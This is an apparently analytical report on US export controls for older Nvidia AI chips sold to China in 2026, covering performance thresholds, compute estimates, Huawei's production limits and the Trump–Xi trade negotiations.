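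The H20, at 4.0 terabytes per second, generates 57 tokens. It has 15% of the H200's computing power but is only 17% slower at this task.

Operators reduce the waiting by answering many users at once, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. By the same simplified arithmetic, the H20 reaches the limit of its computing power at about 37 simultaneous requests and the H200 at about 206. Training is more like serving many users at once, because developers process thousands of tokens together. It therefore depends more on TPP, although McGuire points out in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that it also needs high bandwidth.

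Nvidia's H100 and H200 show the effect of memory, since they have the same TPP and a limit on TPP alone would treat them identically. The H200 has 43% more bandwidth and 76% more memory, and Nvidia reports that it runs Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, 1.9 times as fast. Part of the gain comes from the larger memory, which let the H200 handle 32 requests at a time in Nvidia's comparison, while the H100 handled eight.

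### The ceilings in the January rule

Under the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security offers case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" (the combined speed of the connections between the processor and its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Any chip that reaches either limit faces a presumption of denial.

The table compares the main chips using their makers' peak figures. Rubin's TPP is based on the rate Nvidia quotes for training; the higher rate Nvidia quotes for inference would give a TPP of about 200,000. The 950PR figures come from Huawei's 2025 roadmap.

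| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory (GB) | January ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 96 | Below both |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 141 | Below both |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6.0 | 256 | Below both |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8.0 | 192 | Above both |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | about 60,000 | 8.0 | 288 | Above both |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 140,000 | 22 | 288 | Above both |
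| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,700 | 3.2 | 128 | Chinese chip |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 1.6 | 128 | Chinese chip |

BIS seems to have set the limits to fit AMD's MI325X, which is less than half a percent below the TPP limit. The H200 is about a quarter below both limits.

A chip can fail one of the two tests and pass the other. Nvidia proposed a Blackwell chip for China, the B30A, with about half the computing power of a B300. Its TPP of roughly 30,000 is well over the limit, but its memory would pass because it is slower than the H200's.

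Which Huawei chip is best depends on the measure. The 910C has the higher TPP, while the 950PR is newer and went into mass production in March 2026, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. McGuire puts the 910C's TPP at 80% of the H200's, but cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that it achieves only 60% of the H100's performance in practice. He suggests that the 950's lower TPP could reflect trouble making advanced chips in China. It could also be a design choice, because the 950PR supports 4-bit numbers and Huawei aimed it at inference.

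The 950PR has about half the raw computing power of Nvidia's H100 and H200, which are equal on that measure, so Tom's Hardware cannot be right to place it "somewhere in between" the two in raw computing power. The site also cites an estimate that the 950PR is 2.8 times as fast as the H20, but notes that nobody can verify this because the estimate relies on a 4-bit format that Hopper chips do not support natively.

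On these figures, Trump overstated China's progress when he said, according to RIA Novosti, that China now had its own version of the H200. Huawei did not plan to overtake the H200 on both measures until the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027.

### Where the line could fall

If "older" means at least one generation behind the newest chip on sale, Nvidia could still sell the H200 and might already be able to sell Blackwell. In December 2025 the research firm TrendForce (2025) expected the global market to move to Rubin in the second half of 2026, and EconoTimes' *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia has introduced Rubin. But in his Shenzhen interview, Trump said Blackwell sales were two or three years away and tied them to the arrival of newer processors. Either he does not yet count Rubin as on sale, or he wants a gap of more than one generation.

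A line of this kind would move in large steps. With Blackwell as the newest generation, the best chip China could buy would have a TPP of 15,832. That figure would rise to about 60,000 once Rubin became the newest generation, and to at least 140,000 once Rubin's successor did. Congress may keep the line from moving for a while. EconoTimes reports that a version of the AI Overwatch Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, would block Blackwell sales for at least 18 months and has advanced into negotiations over the annual defence bill.

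The ceilings in the January rule also allow the H200, but they exclude Blackwell until BIS rewrites them. A B200 cut by half, the deepest cut Trump suggested in August 2025, would have a TPP of 18,000 and could fall under both ceilings. But as a new design it would not qualify, because the rule covers only chips that were already commercially available in the United States when BIS published it.

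A fixed limit gets stricter every year relative to the newest chips. The ceiling of 21,000 is 58% of a B200's TPP but only 15% of Rubin's. If Huawei keeps to its roadmap, from 2028 the H200 would be no better on paper than a chip Chinese companies could buy at home, so they would have little reason to import it.

The strictest plausible meaning is H20-class chips only, which would rule out the H200. Brian Mast's first draft of the AI Overwatch Act used the H20 as its threshold in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The draft required the administration to notify Congress of sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20, but it did not ban those sales. "Less advanced" would describe this limit better than "older", since the H20 belongs to the same generation as the H200. The limit would restrict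 training far more than inference, because the H20's memory is nearly as fast as the H200's.

There is little sign that the administration meant the H20. On the day of Trump's remark, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press report, presents his comment as meaning that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. The restrictions at the time allowed licences for the H200. The January ceilings therefore best describe what "older" meant in practice in November 2026, and Trump's comments about Blackwell suggest that he expects to raise them.

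### How many old chips replace a new one

A buyer limited to older chips can try to make up the difference with numbers. In TPP, one B200 equals 2.27 H200s, so matching 10,000 B200s takes about 22,700 H200s. But the two sets of chips are equal only on paper:

- The H200s draw up to 700 watts each, or about 16 megawatts in total, before cooling. At 1,000 watts each, the B200s need 10.

- At the $27,000 per chip that Chinese buyers reportedly paid, the H200s cost about $610 million. Huang said in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000, which makes $300 million to $400 million for the B200s.

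- An H200 server connects up to eight chips at full speed, while Nvidia's largest Blackwell systems connect 72. Training on the H200s would send more data over the slower links between servers, and with more than twice as many chips, something would break more often.

However, the H200s have more total memory than the B200s and about 36% more total memory bandwidth. They could be the better set for running models in 8-bit form, if the owner can afford the electricity.

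Huawei has tried the same approach with weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, and White House officials reportedly found that it performed as well as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP. Tom's Hardware reports that the system draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia equipment. This is a serious drawback, but a country with plenty of electricity and few good chips might accept it.

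As the gap between older and newer chips widens, having more of the older ones becomes a poor substitute for having the newer ones. Matching 10,000 Rubin chips takes about 88,000 H200s, roughly as many as Nvidia seems to have sold China under licence in the quarter to October 2026.

By the same calculation, the threshold for overseas data centres that Morrison Foerster describe equals about 760 H200s, but only 333 B200s or 86 Rubin chips.

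### How much computing power the sales could add

Most estimates of the effect on China were made before anyone knew how few H200s would arrive. They describe what the policy could have allowed, and their results depend heavily on the number of chips assumed.

McGuire's estimate is among the largest. Writing in December 2025, he assumed that Nvidia would export three million H200s to China in 2026. To avoid overstating the effect, he used his high scenario for Huawei's output, which is double his median scenario. China would then gain more computing power in a year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. A month later, BIS ruled out exports on that scale by capping them at half of a chip's American sales.

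The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates how many chips the cap would allow. The think tank starts from about 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold worldwide by the end of 2025, assumes that roughly half were H200s and that 75% of those stayed in the United States, and halves the result. With a small allowance for AMD, its estimate is 817,000 to one million chips. Together, they would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026.

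BIS had approved 879,868 chips by May, which is within this range, so it had probably licensed close to the maximum. The agency's cap would have blocked most of the rest of the 3.4 million chips requested, which helps explain why it approved only about a quarter of them.

BIS, however, approved at least 150,000 of AMD's MI325Xs for subsidiaries of Tencent and ByteDance, while the Institute for Progress estimates that the cap would allow about 29,600. Either AMD had sold far more MI325Xs in the United States than outside researchers believed, or the licences covered more chips than the company could lawfully ship.

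*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from another think tank, IAPS, assumes a similar cap of about 890,000 chips and concludes that China's "total processing power" would rise by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. The figures do not fit a baseline that includes every AI chip in the country. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, which implies a whole stock of about two million. Each H200 counts as one H100 in this measure because it compares only 8-bit operations, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Adding 890,000 would therefore increase the stock by about 45%.

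IAPS's percentage makes more sense as a comparison with roughly one year's new supply. Epoch AI's total is uncertain, since its range for smuggled chips alone is 290,000 to 1.6 million. But even if the total were half as large, the increase would not reach 250%.

Actual sales were much smaller, perhaps 80,000 H200s in the quarter to October, or 89,000 if buyers paid $27,000 each. That adds about 4% to the stock implied by Epoch AI's figures. But it is more than a third of what the Institute for Progress thought China could make in all of 2026, so the chips were still useful to the few companies that received them.

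In another analysis, the Institute for Progress estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China, depending on whether Blackwell chips are counted at their 8-bit or 4-bit speed. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that lead to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. The lead would fall to 1.2 times only if Chinese demand were enormous, and neither government ever allowed unrestricted sales.

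Sales of the H200 can also reduce American computing power, because its design is older but many of the chips are newly made. Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s for China between January and early March 2026, according to the Institute for Progress. An H200 uses six stacks of fast memory and a B200 uses eight stacks of the same kind, so the memory in 100,000 H200s could have gone into 75,000 B200s, which would have had 1.7 times the computing power of those H200s. This is the maximum loss, because it assumes that suppliers cannot make any more of this memory. The calculation does not apply to H200s that Nvidia already had in stock.

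## Whether selling older chips slows China's own chipmaking

Trump defended selling China older chips by saying that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". This supports selling only if China makes fewer or worse chips of its own when it can buy American ones.

### How sales could hold Chinese chipmakers back

A Chinese company that buys an H200 may buy fewer processors from Huawei or another domestic supplier. The supplier then has less to spend on new designs, orders less from its factories and gets less feedback from customers, so its next chip comes later or performs worse. If American sales stop, domestic suppliers should sell more, and their next chips should come sooner or perform better.

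The argument can fail at several points. A chipmaker that loses an order can sell the chip to another customer if one is waiting. Lost revenue matters less if the government replaces it. Extra revenue does not produce more chips if the factories lack memory or machines.

Nvidia's sales of licensed chips in China are large enough to matter. They came to $2.4 billion in one quarter, a fifth of the $12 billion that Fox News' *China's routing of Biden in chip war with US* (2026) gives as Huawei's expected chip revenue for all of 2026.

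But Huawei does not depend on sales alone. Fox News also reports that China gave the company billions in grants after the US imposed controls. Gerard DiPippo of the research organisation RAND expects central and local governments to "keep supporting high-tech industries" even if economic growth stays weak. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* endorses his view.

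Beijing also protects part of the market for Chinese chipmakers. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese chips. Other companies need Chinese approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026). If Chinese companies are not free to buy American chips, offering them those chips cannot take many orders from Huawei.

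### Why Huawei cannot simply make more

The tightest limit on Chinese production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public figure McGuire had found, and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The research group worked out the 2026 total from the memory Huawei could get:

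| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the year's chips therefore depend on foreign HBM, and only 16% use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures speculative. The stockpile matters more than smuggling. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024, before US controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

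From 2027 Huawei will have to rely much more on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, for HBM. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will begin processing 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 55,000 by the end of 2027. It assumes that Huawei's share will slip from 75% to 70% as other Chinese chip designers compete for supplies. Huawei would still get about 70% more wafers than a year earlier, but from a very low base. If it had only Chinese HBM, the total computing power of the chips it produces could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

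The other difficulty is making processors, because US controls keep SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Huawei reportedly got many of the processors in its 910C from TSMC through a shell company. For the 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei switched to smaller pieces of silicon, probably because they are less likely to contain a defect.

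Stopping H200 sales would not relieve either shortage. Extra orders for Huawei would not get SMIC better lithography machines. They might encourage CXMT to expand, but by SemiAnalysis's figures CXMT is already on course to increase its HBM wafers twentyfold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028, and several Chinese customers are competing for them.

The shortages also make it hard for China to "make them themselves". An Ascend 950DT has about half the computing power of an H200, so China would need about 160,000 of them to replace the roughly 80,000 H200s that Nvidia sold it in the quarter to October. That is half of what Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

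McGuire was even more pessimistic about Huawei, writing that a hundredfold increase in its production by 2027 would still leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's later estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026.

### Who is buying what in China

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC in 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Nvidia had 34% of the market and Huawei 28%, followed by Alibaba's chip unit with 7%, Cambricon with 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin with 4% and Hygon with 3%. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks shipped more than in the previous year.

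These figures offer Trump some support. Nvidia sold about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, while Huawei sold up to 270,000 more. If the missing Nvidia chips were mostly H20s, Huawei more than replaced their computing power, because its average chip has about four times the H20's TPP. Chinese suppliers can evidently meet some of the demand left by weak American chips.

But IDC did not say which Nvidia products it had counted, or whether they included Blackwell chips that the US had not licensed. H200 shipments were still trivial in July, so nearly all of the 678,000 must have been other chips. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what happens when China gains or loses access to the H200.

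Forecasters also disagree about how much of the market is left for American companies. TrendForce expected Nvidia and AMD's combined share to fall to 10% in 2026, according to *Китайские компании почти полностью вытеснили AMD и Nvidia* (MPAK, 2026). *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) gives the same split. If 678,000 chips were only 10% of the year's market, Chinese buyers would have to take nearly 6.8 million in total, but IDC's figures imply a market of about two million in the first half, so TrendForce and IDC are presumably counting different things.

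Whether Chinese chipmakers struggle to sell what they produce is a better test of Trump's argument than market share, since Huawei's share can rise just because Nvidia sells less. There is little sign that they are struggling. In October ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Chinese companies would get the equivalent of one million H100s from foreign cloud services in 2026. That is more than the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce. Some companies rent abroad because they want better chips than Huawei's, but renting on this scale still suggests a general shortage.

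### What Horinger adds

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives a sense of how much computing power is at stake. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could supply to their computers. It then uses Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips would be inside.

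An estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs are running at Horinger. Together they have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, though the figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Even so, Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. It has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October therefore added about as much computing power as Huawei's entire Horinger site has. Huawei took almost three years to build that much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the opening of the third AI building to August 2026. A fourth should open in December 2026, but the fifth, which will use Ascend 950s, is not due until February 2028.

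Huawei is one of its own main customers. Cottier and Bye estimate that its Horinger site had taken about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by August. Those orders would not go to Nvidia if the H200 became easier to buy.

### DeepSeek and Huawei's software

American sales are more likely to slow the development of Chinese software than the production of Chinese chips. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software, years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

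Developers who use Huawei's CANN software fix or report its faults. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Each H200 that goes to a leading laboratory may therefore reduce the help Huawei gets, even if Huawei sells every chip it makes.

In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe how shortages have brought the two companies together. Huawei lacks a leading AI laboratory to prove what its chips can do, and DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of several of its programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

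On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950, and said the system was already handling substantial traffic from real users. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input, the median wait for the first token of a reply was 277 milliseconds, and each reply then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. These speeds are good for a live service, and they show that Chinese chips can run a widely used model.

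These figures don't measure the chip's performance alone, however. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that 97.2% of the input was text the system had already processed and stored. Each card took in about 930,000 tokens a second at full load but had to process only 26,000 of them. The article's headline also describes 138 tokens a second as the output of one card, but that is the speed of a single reply, and a card can work on many replies at once.

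DeepSeek estimated that each card would bring in about 118 yuan (roughly $17) an hour at off-peak prices. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000, so a card could earn back its price in about seven weeks of constant work, before electricity and other costs. Real use would be less intense, but a company that could earn close to this much would want Ascend chips whether or not it could buy H200s.

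DeepSeek has not abandoned Nvidia; its published code also supports Blackwell chips. *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (中财网, 2026) presents a Chinese brokerage's view that running models on Huawei's Ascend chips frees Nvidia's for training. If companies divide the work this way, the two kinds of chip partly complement each other, and importing H200s for training need not reduce Huawei's sales of chips for inference.

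### Three changes in supply

If American sales hold back Chinese chipmakers, their output should change when those sales stop or start. The supply of American chips to China changed three times between April 2025 and November 2026, but each change is hard to interpret.

Huawei made more chips in 2025, but the three-month H20 ban that began in April is unlikely to explain much of the increase. Epoch AI allows five months to turn a memory wafer into a finished Ascend chip, which is longer than the ban lasted, and much of what Huawei used that year came from stocks it had built up earlier. Chinese buyers were not immediately short of chips either, since IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million AI chips in China in the first half of 2025 despite the ban. The episode may have persuaded buyers that American supply was unreliable, but both the ban and its reversal would have contributed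 to that.

The US opened H200 sales to China in December 2025, yet Huawei's shipments rose by up to 90% in the first half of 2026. This suggests that permission to buy the H200 was not enough to hurt Chinese chipmakers. It is weaker evidence about the effect of actual sales, because Beijing kept almost all the chips out and, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), was already encouraging companies to use domestic ones.

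The quarter to October is a better test, because H200s were arriving in useful numbers by then. DeepSeek released its Ascend tools during that quarter, and Huawei presented a faster timetable for its next chips at its annual conference in September (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Both companies must have started this work well before the H200s came. The sales did not stop the work, but three months is too short to tell whether they would have slowed it later.

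Nvidia's halt of November 2026 may not explain why DeepSeek published its code two weeks after the announcement. DeepSeek's system was already serving users, and it had released the earlier Ascend tools while Nvidia was still shipping. Given the five-month lag, any effect on chip production could hardly appear before the spring of 2027. Chinese companies also already had H20s and H200s to use in the meantime.

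Even in 2027 it will be difficult to isolate the halt's effect on China's chipmaking. Beijing was already restricting imports, and the US rule on overseas data centres took effect two days later. In the ServerNews forecast, made before that rule, foreign cloud access rises to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027. If BIS refuses many licences, the loss of rented computing power could push far more customers towards Huawei than the loss of 80,000 H200s a quarter.

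### The Chinese version of the argument

Chinese experts and executives make much the same claim as Trump. Huo Jianguo told the Global Times that companies could respond to changes in US policy by adopting domestic chips where these already met their needs. Chen Jing expects wider use of Chinese chips for inference to speed up the shift. The Global Times also describes a June test in which Huawei and a unit of China Mobile ran an Ascend system for long inputs on a live telecoms network. The H200's fast memory gives it an advantage in handling long inputs.

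The evidence about inference supports them. DeepSeek's service and the China Mobile test both show companies adapting to Huawei's hardware, and Shan and Patel give scarcity as a central reason for DeepSeek to do so. But the pressure on companies comes from Beijing as well as Washington. The China Mobile test took place while the US was willing to license H200s and China was keeping them out.

Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that domestic suppliers have won most of China's AI chip sales but not the most demanding work, which is training frontier models.

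Huawei's chairman, Xu Zhijun, has said that US sanctions unintentionally strengthened China's chip industry (*Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China's massive semiconductor supply chain*, 2026). In November 2026, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, asked the New York Times to pass on his thanks to Trump and predicted that China would overtake the US in chips. In *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump*, Stan (2026) contrasts this with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power this year.

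Xu was talking mainly about measures that cut Huawei off from foreign factories and components. These measures gave Chinese suppliers a reason to develop replacements, but they also caused the shortages that now limit Huawei's output. They are poor evidence about the effect of selling finished H200s, which doesn't change Huawei's access to better chipmaking machines.

### How large the effect could be

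Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 is equivalent to about 220,000 H100s a quarter. If every H200 that Nvidia sold in the quarter to October had replaced the same amount of Huawei's computing power, Huawei would have lost sales equal to a little over a third of its output, which is the upper limit. The real loss was probably close to zero because so many Chinese companies were short of chips, though competition from the H200 may have lowered the prices Huawei could charge.

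The effect on software is probably larger, but nobody has measured it. It depends more on a few leading developers than on total sales, and those developers were the companies most likely to get H200s. Selling to them may delay when Huawei's chips become good enough for training.

Much larger sales could slow China's chipmaking. The 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May have at least as much computing power as all the chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026. If Beijing had let them all in, some Chinese chipmakers might well have struggled to find buyers, and lower revenue could have slowed their work. Trump's argument would be strongest in that case, which Beijing's import restrictions make unlikely.

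On the evidence up to early December 2026, Trump is probably right that selling older chips slows China's own chipmaking, but the effect is small at the volumes Nvidia actually sold. Ending those sales would encourage more Chinese developers to work with domestic chips, but would do little to increase the number of chips China can make in the next year or two.

The effect could grow by 2028. According to forecasts that Epoch AI uses, CXMT will be making HBM from more than three times as many wafers at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2026. Huawei also plans to release the Ascend 970, its first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200. If China gets Blackwell in Trump's "two years or three years", it would arrive at about the same time, when a Chinese supplier would have more chips to sell and more to lose from the competition.

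## What the two governments are negotiating, and whether chips are part of it

Trump brought up a "very comprehensive deal" with China when a reporter asked him about the chip bans. The two governments had much to negotiate in the autumn of 2026: a trade truce that was about to expire, tariffs, rare earths, farm purchases and the risks of AI. By early December, neither had confirmed that it was also negotiating over chip sales.

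### The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November

Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen was their third of the year. It lasted an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and continued into an unplanned lunch, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

*President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, gives China's official account of the meeting in English. In it, Xi raises Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal immigration, online fraud and AI, and Trump speaks of fentanyl, farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Neither mentions chips or export controls. Xi comes closest when he asks the two sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade and says they should manage the differences they cannot yet resolve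 and prevent escalation.

Trump's opening remarks, as Ng reported them, dealt with shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's nuclear programme and progress on trade. He also said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account has only the broader principle that AI should stay under human control. Neither the American nor the Chinese account includes any discussion of chips.

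That is weak evidence that the leaders avoided the subject. After the May summit, Trump and his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, gave different accounts of whether chips had come up. Chips could also have come up informally in Shenzhen. The Chinese account is better evidence of what Beijing wanted to publicise. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the remote access rule two days earlier, yet Xi's published remarks contain no complaint about it.

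The leaders settled little in their talks. The meeting brought no tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026), and no new agreement on rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). They did agree to draft an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase they had adopted in May.

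### The September summit and the two-month truce

Most of these disputes were already under negotiation in September, when Xi paid a state visit to Washington. On 20 September Bessent and Greer met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York to prepare for the visit. *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that the officials were trying to clear the way for agreements on trade, AI and critical minerals. Bessent said afterwards that they had focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

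The two governments' most urgent problem was that their November 2025 trade truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. The truce had capped US tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20%, after a trade war in which rates briefly passed 100%. In return, China suspended its newest controls on rare earths and promised general export licences for rare earths and several other minerals, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. and China Reach Deal to Ease Trade Tensions* (2025).

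Bessent announced an extension of the trade truce on 23 September, as Xi arrived. *US says China trade truce extended as Trump welcomes Xi* (2026) reports that China's embassy had no immediate comment and that Xi's written arrival statement did not mention a trade deal. The next day, Xi spoke of a "new joint arrangement" on trade, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

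The extension was for only two months, to 10 January 2027, which suggests the two sides were still far from agreement. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) concluded that the extension pushed tariffs, Chinese purchases, rare-earth supplies and technology restrictions into the next round of talks. This is the best evidence that export controls were on the agenda, but it is a journalist's interpretation, not an official's statement.

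Each government also complained about how the other was keeping the truce. Bessent said China was buying the 25 million tons of soybeans it had promised but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. US officials said rare-earth deliveries were also falling short. In November, China accused the United States of departing from the leaders' consensus with its new chip rule.

According to Ng, the two governments established a Board of Trade after their May summit, and the May and September summits also led to an investment mechanism and a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) calls these goods "nonsensitive". Advanced AI chips are among the most sensitive goods the United States sells, so the framework is unlikely to cover them. The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13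 November, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry said that its working group on agriculture would meet soon.

### What the "comprehensive deal" could be

Trump gave no details of the deal on 20 November, and his phrase could describe at least two negotiations. He may have meant a trade agreement to replace the truce, or the action plan that he and Xi had agreed the day before to draft. Either could be very comprehensive without covering chips.

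But he was answering a question about easing the chip bans, so the most natural reading is that any change to them would depend on the larger deal. He may also have been avoiding the question, since he often moves from a specific subject to a general one.

The claim that the two governments were discussing older chips seems to have come from the reporting. Reuters combined Trump's two separate answers in the opening sentence of its story, as AsiaOne published it, and three days later its reporter asked Guo Jiakun about talks on "this". Reuters may have had other information, but the remarks it quoted do not show that such talks were taking place.

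### What officials have said about chips

Other officials' remarks help a little. The table grades each by how strongly it suggests that the two governments were negotiating over chips.

| Speaker | Date (2026) | Position | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | May | The H200 "did come up" in Beijing | Confirms a conversation |
| Greer | May | The leaders did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting | Denial |
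| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Early September | China had not taken up the H200 offer, and Trump was unlikely to ease controls further | Hint against |
| Bessent | 20 September | The New York talks focused on trade and AI | Silence |
| China's Commerce Ministry | 17 November | Washington should return to settling differences through consultation | Hint in favour |
| Bessent | 20 November | The proper chip restrictions were in place | Hint against |
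| Trump | 20 November | The two sides were discussing a "very comprehensive deal" | Hint in favour |
| Guo | 23 November | China had already stated its position on export controls | Silence |

Trump's remark in May is the only confirmation that the two governments have discussed chips, but a conversation about why China was not buying a chip is not a negotiation. Lutnick's view counts for less than it did in September because he has since lost control of at least part of chip policy.

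Bessent's view counts for more because he negotiates with He Lifeng, his department helped write the remote access rule, and he sat beside Trump in Shenzhen. The next day, he defended the restrictions. If the two leaders had just opened talks on easing them, he would have had good reason to avoid committing himself, so his defense hints that they had not. It is only a hint, because a negotiator might defend the restrictions anyway to avoid making a concession early.

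The Commerce Ministry's statement shows that China wanted to discuss American controls, but not that the United States had agreed to discuss them or that China was asking to buy anything.

### What each side could trade

The two governments have bargained over an export control before. As part of the 2025 truce, the United States delayed until 10 November 2026 a new rule on exports to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. China agreed to end its retaliation against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). If the September extension covered the whole truce, the delay now runs until 10 January. Washington only postponed a restriction and did not promise to sell China any particular chip.

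Offering the H200 would give Trump little leverage, because he has already offered it. BIS had licensed almost 880,000 chips by May, and Beijing let in only a fraction of them. China is unlikely to give up much for more licences, since its own import restrictions would leave them unused. Blackwell would be worth far more to Chinese companies, but Trump was still refusing to sell it at the end of November.

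The remote access rule is more useful in bargaining because it could cut off computing power that Chinese companies already rent abroad, and BIS could soften it without repealing it. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could grant more licences, or it could change the rule after the public comment period. Either concession would be politically difficult, since Republicans such as John Moolenaar had just praised the rule.

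Washington issued the rule three days before Trump met Xi, but the reported history suggests that it did not do so to have something to trade. Trump approved tougher action on 5 November, during a dispute within his cabinet over Megaspeed and chip smuggling. The rule could still become a bargaining counter.

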